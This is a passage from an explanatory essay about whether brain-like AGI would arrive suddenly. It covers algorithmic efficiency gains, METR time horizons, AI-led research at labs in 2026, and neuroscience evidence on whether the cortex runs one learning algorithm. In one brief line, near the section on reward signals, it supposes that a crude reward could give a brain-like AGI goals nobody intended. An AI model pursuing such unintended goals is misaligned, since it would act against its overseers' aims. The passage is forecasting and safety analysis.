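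Image recognition is another test, which Byrnes says he didn't check. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is an efficiency gain of about 70% a year, well above the rate Byrnes sees in LLM algorithms.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues do more than count small tricks. They also offer an explanation for most of the factor of 220 or more that those tricks left unexplained. They trained networks of up to 29 million weights, tiny by current standards, and measured how the error fell as they used more computation *C*. The measurements fit a curve of the form

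error − 1.9 = *a* · *C*^(−*α*)

where 1.9 is the error that no amount of training would remove, *a* is a constant, and *α* sets how fast the rest shrinks. If an old and a new method have the same *α*, the new one saves the same factor of computation at every size. If the new one has a larger *α*, its saving grows with the size of the training run:

saving = *k* · *C*^(1 − *α*_old/*α*_new)

The small tricks were all of the first kind, but the Transformer was of the second kind. It needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers then extrapolated to the computing budgets that companies actually used. They estimated that the Transformer needs about 77 times less computation at 2017 budgets, and that an early Transformer, without later refinements, needs about 352 times less at 2023 budgets.

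Another gain that grows with size came from a 2022 correction to how developers divide a training budget between a bigger network and more text, which reached a factor of 3.7 by 2023. All other improvements together contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360, within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 that the researchers set out to explain. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the two that grow with size make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain.

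These totals are extrapolated from curves for very small models across several orders of magnitude, and the researchers warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The totals also exclude training models to reason at length, which, by another estimate, is equivalent to ten times more pretraining.

These results give Byrnes some support, because they count against the idea that progress must consist of thousands of small discoveries. One idea, the Transformer, supplies 72% of the gains on the logarithmic scale, and the researchers describe progress as long periods of refinement between rare changes of design. The small tricks also overlap. All the changes they tested gave a gain of 7.9 times together, while multiplying their separate effects predicts 21.7. But the Transformer's advantage took years to show its full size, because companies had to increase their training budgets step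 by step, so a single sudden idea changed what AI could do fairly gradually. If a cortical algorithm's advantage also grew with training budgets, its effects could be just as gradual even if its discovery were sudden.

The result also suggests that the algorithm could be hard to recognise on a few chips. Gundlach and colleagues note that improvements of this kind can look modest in small experiments, and that some might even make small models worse. A researcher could test the right algorithm on a toy problem, see little benefit and abandon it. The first to notice its value might be those who could afford to run it at full size, which would favour large companies over the small team in Byrnes's scenario.

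This obstacle may be weak in practice. The Transformer already beat the LSTM several times over in the smallest experiments, so a determined researcher would have noticed its advantage. And if Byrnes is right that one graphics card can run the algorithm at full size, nobody needs a cluster to test it properly. The obstacle is serious only if human-level learning takes far more hardware than he believes.

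### Observations that would separate the two views

Christiano's test of world output may fail to distinguish a gradual arrival from a sudden one. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for years while too small to affect total output, then quickly dominate it. AI would have improved gradually, yet the four-year doubling would never occur. Yudkowsky expects a similar result because he thinks regulation will keep useful AI out of most of the economy until the end.

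In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something else to bet on. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve slightly, and then speed up programming considerably before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Coding assistants have since improved much as Christiano expected. But they are LLMs, which Byrnes also expects to improve step by step, so their progress is little evidence about how a different kind of AI would develop.

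A better time to compare Byrnes's and Greenblatt's predictions is when a system that isn't an LLM first does something valuable that LLMs can't. If Byrnes is right, the system will run on modest hardware, learn little from human text, and lead to superintelligence within about two years. If Greenblatt is right, it will probably need a large cluster, rely on an LLM or human data, and have a high cost per task. That cost would then fall measurably each year while the system remained short of superintelligence.

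By then there might be little time to act on the answer, so earlier evidence would be more useful. Researchers could give a small brain-like learner human examples to imitate and see whether it learns faster or slower, which would test the argument about Alice directly. They could also measure how much skill such a learner gains from each tenfold increase in computation, on tasks where human performance provides a scale. A gain near 4 standard deviations would support Byrnes, and one near 1.2 would support Greenblatt. Results from toy systems might not carry over to powerful ones. But Byrnes's forecast allows for years of toy systems before anything impressive happens, so researchers should have time to run both experiments.

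## The case that large language models get there first

If LLMs reach AGI first, it matters much less how suddenly brain-like AI would arrive. Most people in AI safety expect this, for different reasons. Some think deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that LLMs depend on, already does most of what the cortex does, so there is no major secret left to find. Others think only that LLMs are improving fast enough to get there first, however the cortex works. A third group expects LLM agents, programs that work through long tasks on their own, to invent the next paradigm, a family of AI systems with its own basic way of learning. The new paradigm would then be one more step in an acceleration that has already begun.

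### Whether deep learning already does the cortex's job

Artificial neural networks began as a theory of the brain. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were trying to describe the human nervous system when they proposed that each neuron acts as a logic device that is either on or off, and that a network of neurons can perform simple calculations (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Beren Millidge wrote in *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* (2023) that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". He argues that the cortex and an LLM are both very large networks that learn from raw data without labels, and that such networks now handle language and nearly all the senses. He thinks people have built an artificial cortex but no artificial subcortex (the subcortex is the older part of the brain beneath the cortex), and he doubts that automating most intellectual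 work requires one.

Millidge had compared the sizes of the brain and machine learning models a year earlier, in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022). He counted each synapse, a connection between two neurons, as one weight. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and at 1,000 synapses each that makes 16 trillion weights. He estimated that the two classic language areas have 400 to 700 billion. Google's PaLM, then among the largest language models, had 540 billion, and Millidge thought such models were roughly as good with language as people are.

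The match is weaker for hearing. The same method gives an estimate of 700 billion to a trillion weights for the auditory cortex, yet OpenAI's Whisper, with 1.2 billion weights, transcribes speech about as well as a person. Millidge suggests that the brain is either very inefficient with sound or does much more with it than transcribe. He calls his assumptions crude and would not be surprised by a tenfold error. Because the method fits language but misses hearing by a factor of several hundred, it is weak evidence that networks and brains need the same size for the same skill.

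Neuroscientists have found other resemblances between AI and the brain. Kevin Nejad and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a model of the cortex's layers that learns on the same principles as modern AI. Rui Ponte Costa, who runs the laboratory, says the layers may suit self-supervised learning, which means learning to predict one part of the data from the rest. Experiments can now test the model's predictions. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?*, a repost of a magazine article, describes researchers who use AI networks to make much better models of cortical regions. One of them, Badr AlKhamissi, thinks the resemblance is "probably" growing as AI improves.

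Millidge doesn't claim that LLMs learn the same way as the brain, and two systems can do similar things while learning differently. LLMs learn by backpropagation, which traces an error backwards through the network to work out how much each weight contributed to it. He thinks the brain probably can't do this, because a synapse has access only to local information, and he says nobody knows what it does instead. He also suspects that the brain's method needs less data. Millidge and Byrnes agree that the cortical learning rule is unknown, but disagree about how much anyone would gain by finding it.

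Asterisk takes a position between them. It divides AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have substantially mastered the first two but barely explored training signals, which tell a network what to learn. A reader of Byrnes who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures, likewise expected AGI to consist of an LLM with extra parts attached. If so, the companies that make LLMs would already have most of the parts AGI needs.

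Another reader pointed to three rivals of the Transformer, RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM. Each keeps a compact running memory of a text, whereas a Transformer looks back over everything so far. They perform only about as well as Transformers, so he inferred that all these designs share a bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. He also suspected that the search for a simple core of intelligence is biased. In his view, people dismiss deep learning as a hack because they know every part of it, while the brain's method seems simple to them because they don't know what it is.

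The parity is real, but all of these designs learn by backpropagation from human text. As another reader replied, it is weak evidence about a learner that uses neither. Byrnes adds that designs can differ greatly even within deep learning, as the Transformer and the LSTM do.

### The record of 2026

The case that LLMs will reach AGI first depends more on how fast they are improving than on neuroscience. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks this improvement using time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos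 Preview at 16 hours or more.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if AI systems could complete 16-hour tasks one spring, they would complete tasks that take a working month, about 170 hours, by the following summer.

The chart can't show whether that is happening. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the curve is missing its most recent stretch, which is the part that matters here. In March 2026, METR also cut its values for recent models by up to 20% after correcting its method. Its tasks also mostly involve software. Byrnes says AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on commissioned data and practice environments, especially for coding, so people shouldn't assume that LLMs are equally good at work nobody has targeted.

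Byrnes nonetheless revised his position in an interview in February 2026. He said he had never held a strong view on how far LLMs would get but, if forced to guess, would have predicted less than they have achieved. He also withdrew his prediction that LLMs would "plateau", pointing out that chess programs haven't plateaued, since they still get better at chess. He now says instead that LLMs will never match a human brain in certain respects.

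The new wording is more careful but harder to test. METR's chart could have refuted a prediction that LLMs would stop improving, but not a prediction that they will always lack something the chart doesn't measure.

### Agents that do research

Anthropic (June 2026) says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days while people choose the priorities. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

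Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) notes that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes an outside check that gave agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' results.

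If AI labour had doubled the speed of research for any length of time, the best models should be improving faster. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and its September 2026 data insight found that the highest score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was about 16 points a year, which is no sign of a sustained doubling. Research might speed up before the index does, and a shortage of chips for experiments could hide a gain in labour, but the acceleration this view depends on has so far appeared in the companies' accounts of their work and not in the models.

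Byrnes expects LLMs to help find the next paradigm much as Google, programming tools and online paper archives do. That comparison looks strained in 2026, when LLMs can write most of a company's code. But the evidence doesn't refute his narrower point that LLMs will aid the search rather than carry it out themselves. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did the engineering well but showed poor judgement, and finding a new paradigm takes a great deal of judgement.

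He adds that he isn't sure he would care if he were wrong. Thousands of people already work on the dangers of a world with powerful LLMs, and he wants to know what happens after the change. But being wrong would matter for his forecast. Unlike an obscure group with one graphics card, an LLM company whose agents found the cortical algorithm would have enormous computing resources and an automated research staff, and it would know what it had found.

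### Why needing a new paradigm may not mean a long wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues against the view that AGI is too far off to worry about if LLMs can't become AGI. He pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks how new a paradigm AGI would need. AGI will very likely use neural networks, as LLMs do, because the brain is a neural network, and it will probably use deep learning too. Even sceptics such as Yann LeCun usually think the field went wrong with the Transformer, in 2017.

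He then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a number of years will probably last about as many again. If nothing has displaced a method in *a* years, the chance that something will do so within the next *t* years is

*t* / (*a* + *t*)

The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so an advance of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. An advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, has a 50% chance of arriving within 16 years and a 25% chance within a little over five. The 25% mark is about when people who believe in LLMs expect AGI anyway.

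The rule is crude because each estimate comes from a single interval, and it gives long waits as much probability as short ones. It gives a 25% chance that the next Transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, and that the next one the size of deep learning takes more than 48. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will soon add to their work. His conclusion holds even though the rule is crude, because a one-in-four chance within five years is enough to refute the claim that AGI is safely remote.

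He expects companies to make full use of the new method soon after it is invented. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale, and they now have the computers. He also thinks they won't seriously pursue alternatives while LLMs still improve with scale. If LLMs stop improving, he expects companies to spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, after which progress will resume where LLMs left off and at the same rate.

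Byrnes could accept nearly all of this except the conclusion. He likes to point out that deep learning was a backwater in 2012, and he asks which paradigm is a backwater today. But he sees no reason why a new learning algorithm should continue the LLM curve, since its performance would depend on computation in a different way. Alexander's own reasoning about computers gives this view some support, because if the data centres are ready when the algorithm arrives, the new method need not improve at the old pace.

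### What Byrnes thinks LLMs will never do

Byrnes is skeptical of LLMs because he thinks their power comes from imitation. He argues that they do well when a problem resembles something in the training data, though he grants that "resembles" covers a great deal. Olympiad mathematics problems, for example, are supposed to be original, but people have published tens of thousands of them with solutions, and the number of techniques for solving them is limited. He expects LLMs to struggle with subjects that no book or website covers and for which nobody has commissioned data. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing an odd programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than an LLM agent could.

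Byrnes attributes this to where a model keeps its knowledge. Most of it is in the weights, which training fixes before release. Anything the model works out later is in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at once. Byrnes allows that an LLM might invent a concept as hard as the scheme, a basic object of modern algebraic geometry, if existing knowledge had brought it close. He doubts that it could then explore the idea for months and build further ideas on it within the context window. He imagines millions of LLMs in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data. He thinks they would not match humans, who invented science and a global economy in the same position.

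A reader replied that civilisation doesn't depend on lifelong learning either, because each generation gives the next a better start. A million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, and a month later the company could train the model's successor on all of it.

Byrnes thinks this would fail, because the models would train on their own mistakes. He and another reader worked through the simplest case. Engineers sample a model's output at a temperature *T*, a setting that makes its choices more or less predictable. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, the token appears with a probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*), and enough training on that output makes this the model's new probability. After *n* rounds, it is proportional to

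*p*^(1/*T*ⁿ)

At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5, a token that starts at 60%, with one alternative at 40%, reaches 96% after three rounds, even though the model has learned nothing.

A company would do better to let the model think at length and then train it only on the finished work. Byrnes calls that "not obviously crazy" and expects it to help a little. But some of the finished work would be wrong, and training would store the errors in the weights. Each round would build on the errors of the last, so the model would get worse over time. He concludes that LLMs cannot create knowledge in the open-ended way people do.

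This argument is strongest where nobody can check the answers. Readers objected that agents could run experiments and submit their work to human reviewers, so they would learn from the world as well as from themselves. In mathematics, a computer can do the checking. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software verify each step. A company could train the next model on those proofs with little risk of locking in errors. Byrnes answers that human mathematicians built their subject without proof-checking software, which is true, but an LLM doesn't have to work without it.

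The case against Byrnes would be strong if successive models, each learning from the work of the last, kept getting better at inventing and using new concepts in a field where software can't check the results and people supply no fresh data. It would be stronger still if LLM agents worked out a new paradigm while people provided only the chips. An LLM passing Byrnes's company-founding test, which he says none ever will, would also count against him, and anyone could see it happen. People who expect LLMs to get there first would have to reconsider if time horizons kept lengthening on the kinds of task for which companies buy data, while unfamiliar work still needed a person to get the agent unstuck every few hours. People who expect LLMs to accelerate research would have to reconsider if Claude's share of Anthropic's research approached 100% and the best models still improved at today's rate.

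## Whether the cortex runs one learning algorithm

If the cortex learns by one general procedure, a neuroscientist who worked it out in one area would be most of the way to understanding the others. This prospect makes modular theories attractive, according to *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990). If the cortex instead uses dozens of procedures, people would probably discover them one at a time, and AI would improve a little with each. The forecast of a sudden arrival therefore depends on the cortex being somewhat uniform.

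The idea of a uniform cortex comes mostly from Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In the 1950s he recorded neurons in the part of the cat cortex that handles touch and found that those stacked above one another respond to similar stimuli. In 1978 he wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", and nothing intrinsically sensory about the sensory cortex, in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*. He thought every area processes its signals in much the same way, so understanding one local circuit would explain a great deal about all areas.

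Mountcastle wrote about processing, and Jeff Hawkins, who later built a theory of intelligence on the column, described the idea as a common algorithm. Byrnes's claim is about learning. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he accepts that areas differ in their layers, cell shapes and wiring, but he thinks someone who understood any one area really well would be well on the way to understanding the rest. He compares the differences to the settings and layouts that engineers vary between neural networks with the same training procedure.

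One of Byrnes's reasons is that three-layer cortex blends gradually into six-layer cortex, which he takes as evidence that both run versions of one algorithm. An engineer can gradually shrink some layers of a neural network to nothing and still have a working learner at every step, whereas no series of useful programs leads from one that sorts lists to one that solves logic puzzles. The inference is reasonable, but anatomists see a gradation in structure, and the computation might not change gradually with it.

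### Eyes wired to the auditory cortex

The best-known experiments on this question come from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. His team operated on newborn ferrets to remove the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which passes sound signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. The researchers did not alter the cortex.

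Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that the auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets contained a map of visual space in place of its usual map of sound frequency. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for orientation tuning, a typical property of visual cortex in which a neuron responds most strongly to lines at one angle. They showed the animals stripes at various angles, imaged the cortex, and recorded from single neurons. Tuning was as sharp in the rewired auditory cortex as in normal visual cortex. The same stripes produced no response in the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets.

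The layout was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, where patches that prefer different angles meet at points, like the blades of a pinwheel. The visual cortex had 4.5 pinwheels per square millimetre and the rewired cortex had 1.1. The rewired cortex's patches were also larger and less regular, and its long-range connections were patchier than in normal auditory cortex but less patchy than in visual cortex. The imaging comparison used only four rewired and three normal animals. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur cautioned that the environment does not write on a blank slate and that a basic genetic program constrains what it can do.

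The team then tested whether the animals could use these signals. They trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, and the ferrets recognised lights as lights even when relying mainly on the rewired route. After the team destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets still responded to sounds but largely lost the ability to respond to lights on the opposite side of their body, which the rewired route had handled.

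Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex guided visual behaviour but doubt that it acquired a new kind of computation. The ferrets only had to detect a light, which does not require orientation tuning. Auditory and visual cortex also share a basic plan, in which signals from the thalamus arrive in layer 4, local connections amplify them, and inhibition from neighbouring neurons shapes the response. The auditory cortex may therefore have performed its usual computation on visual input. Sur's team had favoured a similar explanation, that primary sensory areas perform "similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

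This sceptical reading supports Mountcastle's view. Makin and Krakauer deny that an area can change what it computes, but if auditory and visual cortex already compute much the same thing, neither would need to change. Their doubt matters more for the rest of the cortex. They say it is an open question whether the experiment would have worked if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which lacks the features that primary sensory areas share. Nobody has tested this, and the forecast depends on it because the prefrontal cortex is important for planning and reasoning.

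### The visual cortex of people born blind

Blindness provides a natural version of the experiment. Blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. In one study, magnetic pulses over the back of the head doubled blind readers' Braille errors. *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex* cites numerous studies in which the primary visual cortex of people born blind takes part in understanding and producing language, often mainly on the left side, as in the usual language areas. This activity increases with the complexity of the language, according to work cited in *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*.

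Language has little in common with detecting edges, so this is probably the best human evidence that an area of cortex can learn something far from its normal function. But other parts of the visual cortex seem to keep their specialities. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes an area for visual space that processes the location of sounds in blind people, and an area for visual motion that responds to movement they hear or feel. Something other than visual experience must determine those specialities. It could be each area's innate connections to the rest of the brain, which would fit Byrnes's view, or a computation peculiar to the area, which would count against it.

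Makin and Krakauer also doubt that the visual cortex of blind people receives new input. Sighted people's visual cortex may receive weak signals from other senses, which blindness could amplify. They find it suspicious that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the touch area did, since the visual cortex should not matter more for touch than the touch area itself. Such pulses also affect tissue beyond their target, so they cannot show exactly which area Braille reading depends on.

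Brain damage in infants is harder to reconcile with the uniform view. Byrnes says some infants recover fully from various kinds of brain damage, and concludes that human intelligence needs only part of the cortex's elaborate layout. Makin and Krakauer point out that most people who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities. Some children do develop normal language after damage to the left side of the brain, but they use the corresponding areas on the right, which also contribute to language in healthy people. If any part of the cortex could learn any job, one would expect more children to recover. But strokes also destroy the fibres that connect areas, so poor recovery does not prove that the surviving cortex is specialised.

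### Whether the cortex starts with nothing

Byrnes used to claim that about 96% of the brain by volume learns from scratch, and a Foresight Institute summary of one of his talks still gives that figure. In July 2024 he lowered it to more than 90%, because he had decided that parts of the pallidum work more like the brainstem and that the thalamus does other things besides helping the cortex learn. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum adds about 10%.

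The percentage does not measure uniformity, because by Byrnes's definition a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms would still learn from scratch. He does argue that uniformity implies learning from scratch, since areas that run the same algorithm can only come to do different things by learning them.

He has more direct evidence from newborns. According to one review he cites, the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and gradually begins to do so over the first year and beyond. This evidence is hard to interpret because a three-month-old baby has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

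Byrnes also points to wiring that seems random at small scales. The cerebellum contains some 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. If chance determines which nearby signals each cell receives, evolution cannot have prepared the next neurons to interpret the result, so they have to learn to do so. He thinks something similar happens in layer 4 of many cortical areas.

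A neuroscientist who replied to Byrnes disputed this for the cortex. Connections from layer 4 to the layers above are not random, at least in mature animals, and neurons in the visual cortex still have orientation tuning in animals whose eyelids researchers had sewn shut. Byrnes accepts that learning can begin in the womb, perhaps from spontaneous waves of activity in the retina. His critic eventually agreed that a program starting from random connections could end up in much the same state as the brain, though it might take longer. If so, an innate head start would affect how long a machine takes to train more than whether it can succeed.

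### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can hold at most

3 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits ≈ 750 megabytes

The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. Storing one bit about each would take about 17,000 times the capacity of the genome. A full wiring list would also have to identify the neuron at the other end of each synapse. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so the list would need roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing and adjusting connections.

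The genome's size limits the length of the rules and excludes an innate encyclopedia, but it is no evidence that the cortex has one learning algorithm instead of twenty. The reinforcement-learning procedure that a programmer estimated at 500 lines of code would take about 20 kilobytes, at 40 characters a line. Even if only one megabyte of the genome describes the brain, as one of Byrnes's readers estimated, fifty procedures of that length would fit.

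One critic objected that machinery in the cell and the womb constructs parts of the brain's algorithm during development, so the algorithm is more complex than the genome's size suggests. He added that evolution has probably compressed the genome, so it could contain more ideas than a tidy program of the same length. Byrnes answered that the genome also specifies that machinery, so the machinery adds little information. He thinks the chemical marks that regulate genes carry much less design information than the genome does.

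A short algorithm can still be hard to find. A few lines of code can produce millions of digits of pi, and someone who saw only the digits might never guess how short the program was. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because they study the grown brain and have to infer the rules that produced it.

Byrnes relies more on his point that people can learn rocket engineering and other things that evolution did not prepare them for. He thinks a procedure that can do this must depend on very general regularities, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things. He can't see how a horribly complicated procedure could learn such things. This is a good argument against separate learning procedures for separate subjects. It is a weaker argument against procedures that do different jobs in every subject. For example, one might store events, another keep steps in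 order and a third choose between plans, and rocket engineering would use all three.

### Where the areas differ

Much of the evidence against uniformity concerns the column. If the column is the cortex's building block, it should be a distinct unit that performs the same computation everywhere. In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Haueis and Margulies (2026) list problems with the column that have persisted through seven decades of research. Neurons' responses change abruptly about every half millimetre in the cortex Mountcastle studied, but stained tissue shows no borders there. In response, he proposed a much narrower minicolumn whose neurons connect mainly with one another. Researchers later found that 90% of the synapses link to neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre outside it.

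Many areas are not columnar. The auditory cortex, for example, has several maps, but they often occupy only some of the layers. Columns also vary between species and between individuals. Rats and squirrels have no orientation columns, though they have neurons sharply tuned to orientation, and about 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the columns that separate signals from the two eyes.

In 2005, fifty years after Mountcastle's discovery, the visual neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed this evidence in "The cortical column: a structure without a function". They concluded that "the column may have no function" (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*). They thought understanding the cortex would require painstakingly describing the circuits of each area. Others still defend the column. *Columnar connectome* describes the cortex as a sheet of functional units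 less than a millimetre wide, drawing especially on studies of primate visual cortex.

Mountcastle's larger idea could still hold even though the column is not a universal unit. A rat's neurons are well tuned without columns, so the tuning cannot depend on them. Cortical areas would instead need to share a pattern of connections between types of neuron, and that pattern need not have visible borders. One proposed pattern is the canonical microcircuit, in which layer 4 receives weak signals from the thalamus and passes them to layers 2 and 3. Those layers exchange signals with layer 5, which sends them to layer 6 and out of the cortex. Researchers worked out this circuit in the visual cortex of cats, and Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether it holds across mammals.

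Kenneth Harris and Gordon Shepherd took a middle position in their 2015 review of cell types and connections across cortical areas. They found a few main classes of neuron with similar properties and connections throughout the cortex, and a basic circuit that each area modifies, much as vertebrae are variations on one shape. This fits how the cortex develops. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes a cortex that starts as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Gradients of regulatory molecules then mark out regions, and neural activity helps form the details of each area.

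Similar circuits might still compute different things. In 2014 Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean suggested that the cortex might contain many distinct computational building blocks, and compared it to a chip whose blocks engineers can configure for different functions. If they are right, someone could trace every connection in the visual cortex, find the same connections in the language areas, and still not know what the language areas do. Byrnes would describe these variations as different settings of one algorithm. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new algorithm, but it matters in practice because an engineer can try out different settings by running a program many times, whereas somebody has to think of a new algorithm.

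### What lies outside the cortex

A complete theory of the cortex would still leave out structures that work with it. Mountcastle himself thought that the brain's major structures consist of repeated circuits, but that the circuits' connections and processing differ between structures. On his view, even if processing is the same throughout the cortex, it would be different in the basal ganglia, which help to select actions, and in the cerebellum.

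Byrnes thinks the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, runs a separate algorithm that learns to make short-term predictions from error signals. He also counts the thalamus as partly a component of the cortex's algorithm, so a theory of the cortex alone might not yield a working program. He considers the cerebellum optional for AGI because people can live independently and hold down a job without one, even though it contains more than half the brain's neurons.

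Innate reward signals may be the most important of the omitted parts, since a learner without them has no goal. Byrnes gives the example of songbirds, in which some dopamine neurons in the brainstem signal the quality of the bird's song to the areas that control singing, presumably to train those areas. Humans probably depend on many such signals, including ones that draw infants' attention to faces and speech, and nobody has a full list.

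A breakthrough in cortical theory alone could therefore have very different results. If ordinary reinforcement learning can replace the striatum, and a crude reward for curiosity or success can replace the drives, the cortical algorithm would be close to the last missing piece. Byrnes leans towards this view because he thinks AI researchers already know the other useful ingredients. But if general competence needs a careful sequence of rewards, the breakthrough would first produce an excellent predictor of sights and sounds that did little on its own. Researchers would then have to search for rewards that made it competent, and each partial success would be visible. Asterisk describes training signals as the least explored part of AI, which gives some reason to expect this second outcome.

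Making a brain-like AGI capable may also be easier than making it safe. In the summary of *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes treats the design of the reward as critical to safety. A crude reward might make the system very capable without giving it goals that anybody intended.

### How uniform the cortex has to be

Byrnes says his argument does not depend on the cortex running a single learning algorithm, because a learning procedure is much simpler than what it learns. That may show that people could work out how the cortex learns, but it does not support his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years between the first impressive system and superintelligence. If planning, language and memory each used a separate procedure, researchers would probably discover the procedures years apart, and a system with only some of them could be useful.

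The forecast could still hold if the visual cortex learns in its own way, as long as the areas for language, planning and reasoning share one procedure and the remaining differences are few enough to copy or to find by trial and error. A wiring plan for 180 areas would be small enough. A yes-or-no entry for every possible one-way connection between two areas takes 180 × 179 = 32,220 bits, or about 4 kilobytes, and researchers could take many of the entries from published maps. Differences in how synapses change with experience would be a much bigger obstacle, because anatomical maps do not record them.

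The most informative animal experiment would repeat the ferret surgery but send the visual signals to the prefrontal cortex. The animals would have to distinguish shapes or angles, since detecting a light is too easy. If they succeeded, and lost the ability when researchers disabled the rewired area, that would be strong evidence that sensory and prefrontal cortex share a learning procedure. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the prefrontal cortex may mature too late or lack a suitable relay from the thalamus. Researchers could also stimulate the same classes of neuron in visual, motor and prefrontal cortex, with the same timing and chemical signals, and compare how the connections change. Very different changes would count against a single algorithm, but matching changes wouldn't show that the areas use them to compute the same thing.

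A working program would settle the question for practical purposes. Researchers would build it to reproduce learning in one area of the cortex, then adjust only its settings to match anatomists' measurements of other areas, and see whether it learned to hear, control a limb or plan. Success with the senses alone would not be enough because, like the ferret experiments, it would leave open whether the same algorithm handles movement and planning. Success with planning would show that the algorithm is general, but by then the researchers would have most of what the forecast expects someone to discover.

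## Claimed cortical breakthroughs and what they delivered

For more than twenty years, people have claimed to understand the cortex well enough to build intelligent machines. Several of them wrote programs, and we can compare the results with their claims and with what ordinary machine learning achieved on the same tasks.

### Hierarchical Temporal Memory

Jeff Hawkins became known for the PalmPilot, a handheld computer of the 1990s, and then turned to neuroscience. In the subtitle of his book *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, he promised "the Creation of Truly Intelligent Machines". Hawkins thinks the cortex is above all an organ of prediction, which stores sequences of patterns, recalls a whole sequence from a fragment, and so constantly anticipates the next sensory input. Like Mountcastle, he took the cortex's uniform appearance as a sign that one algorithm runs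 throughout it. In 2005 he co-founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. Their software became known as Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM).

HTM first turns each input into a sparse pattern, a long row of 0s with a few 1s. Through connections from the input, each 1 switches on a small stack of simulated neurons. According to *Neuroscience-Inspired Algorithms for the Predictive Maintenance of Manufacturing Systems* (2021), a neuron can be inactive, active or predictive. Connections from other neurons put some neurons into the predictive state, which primes them to fire if their stack receives input next.

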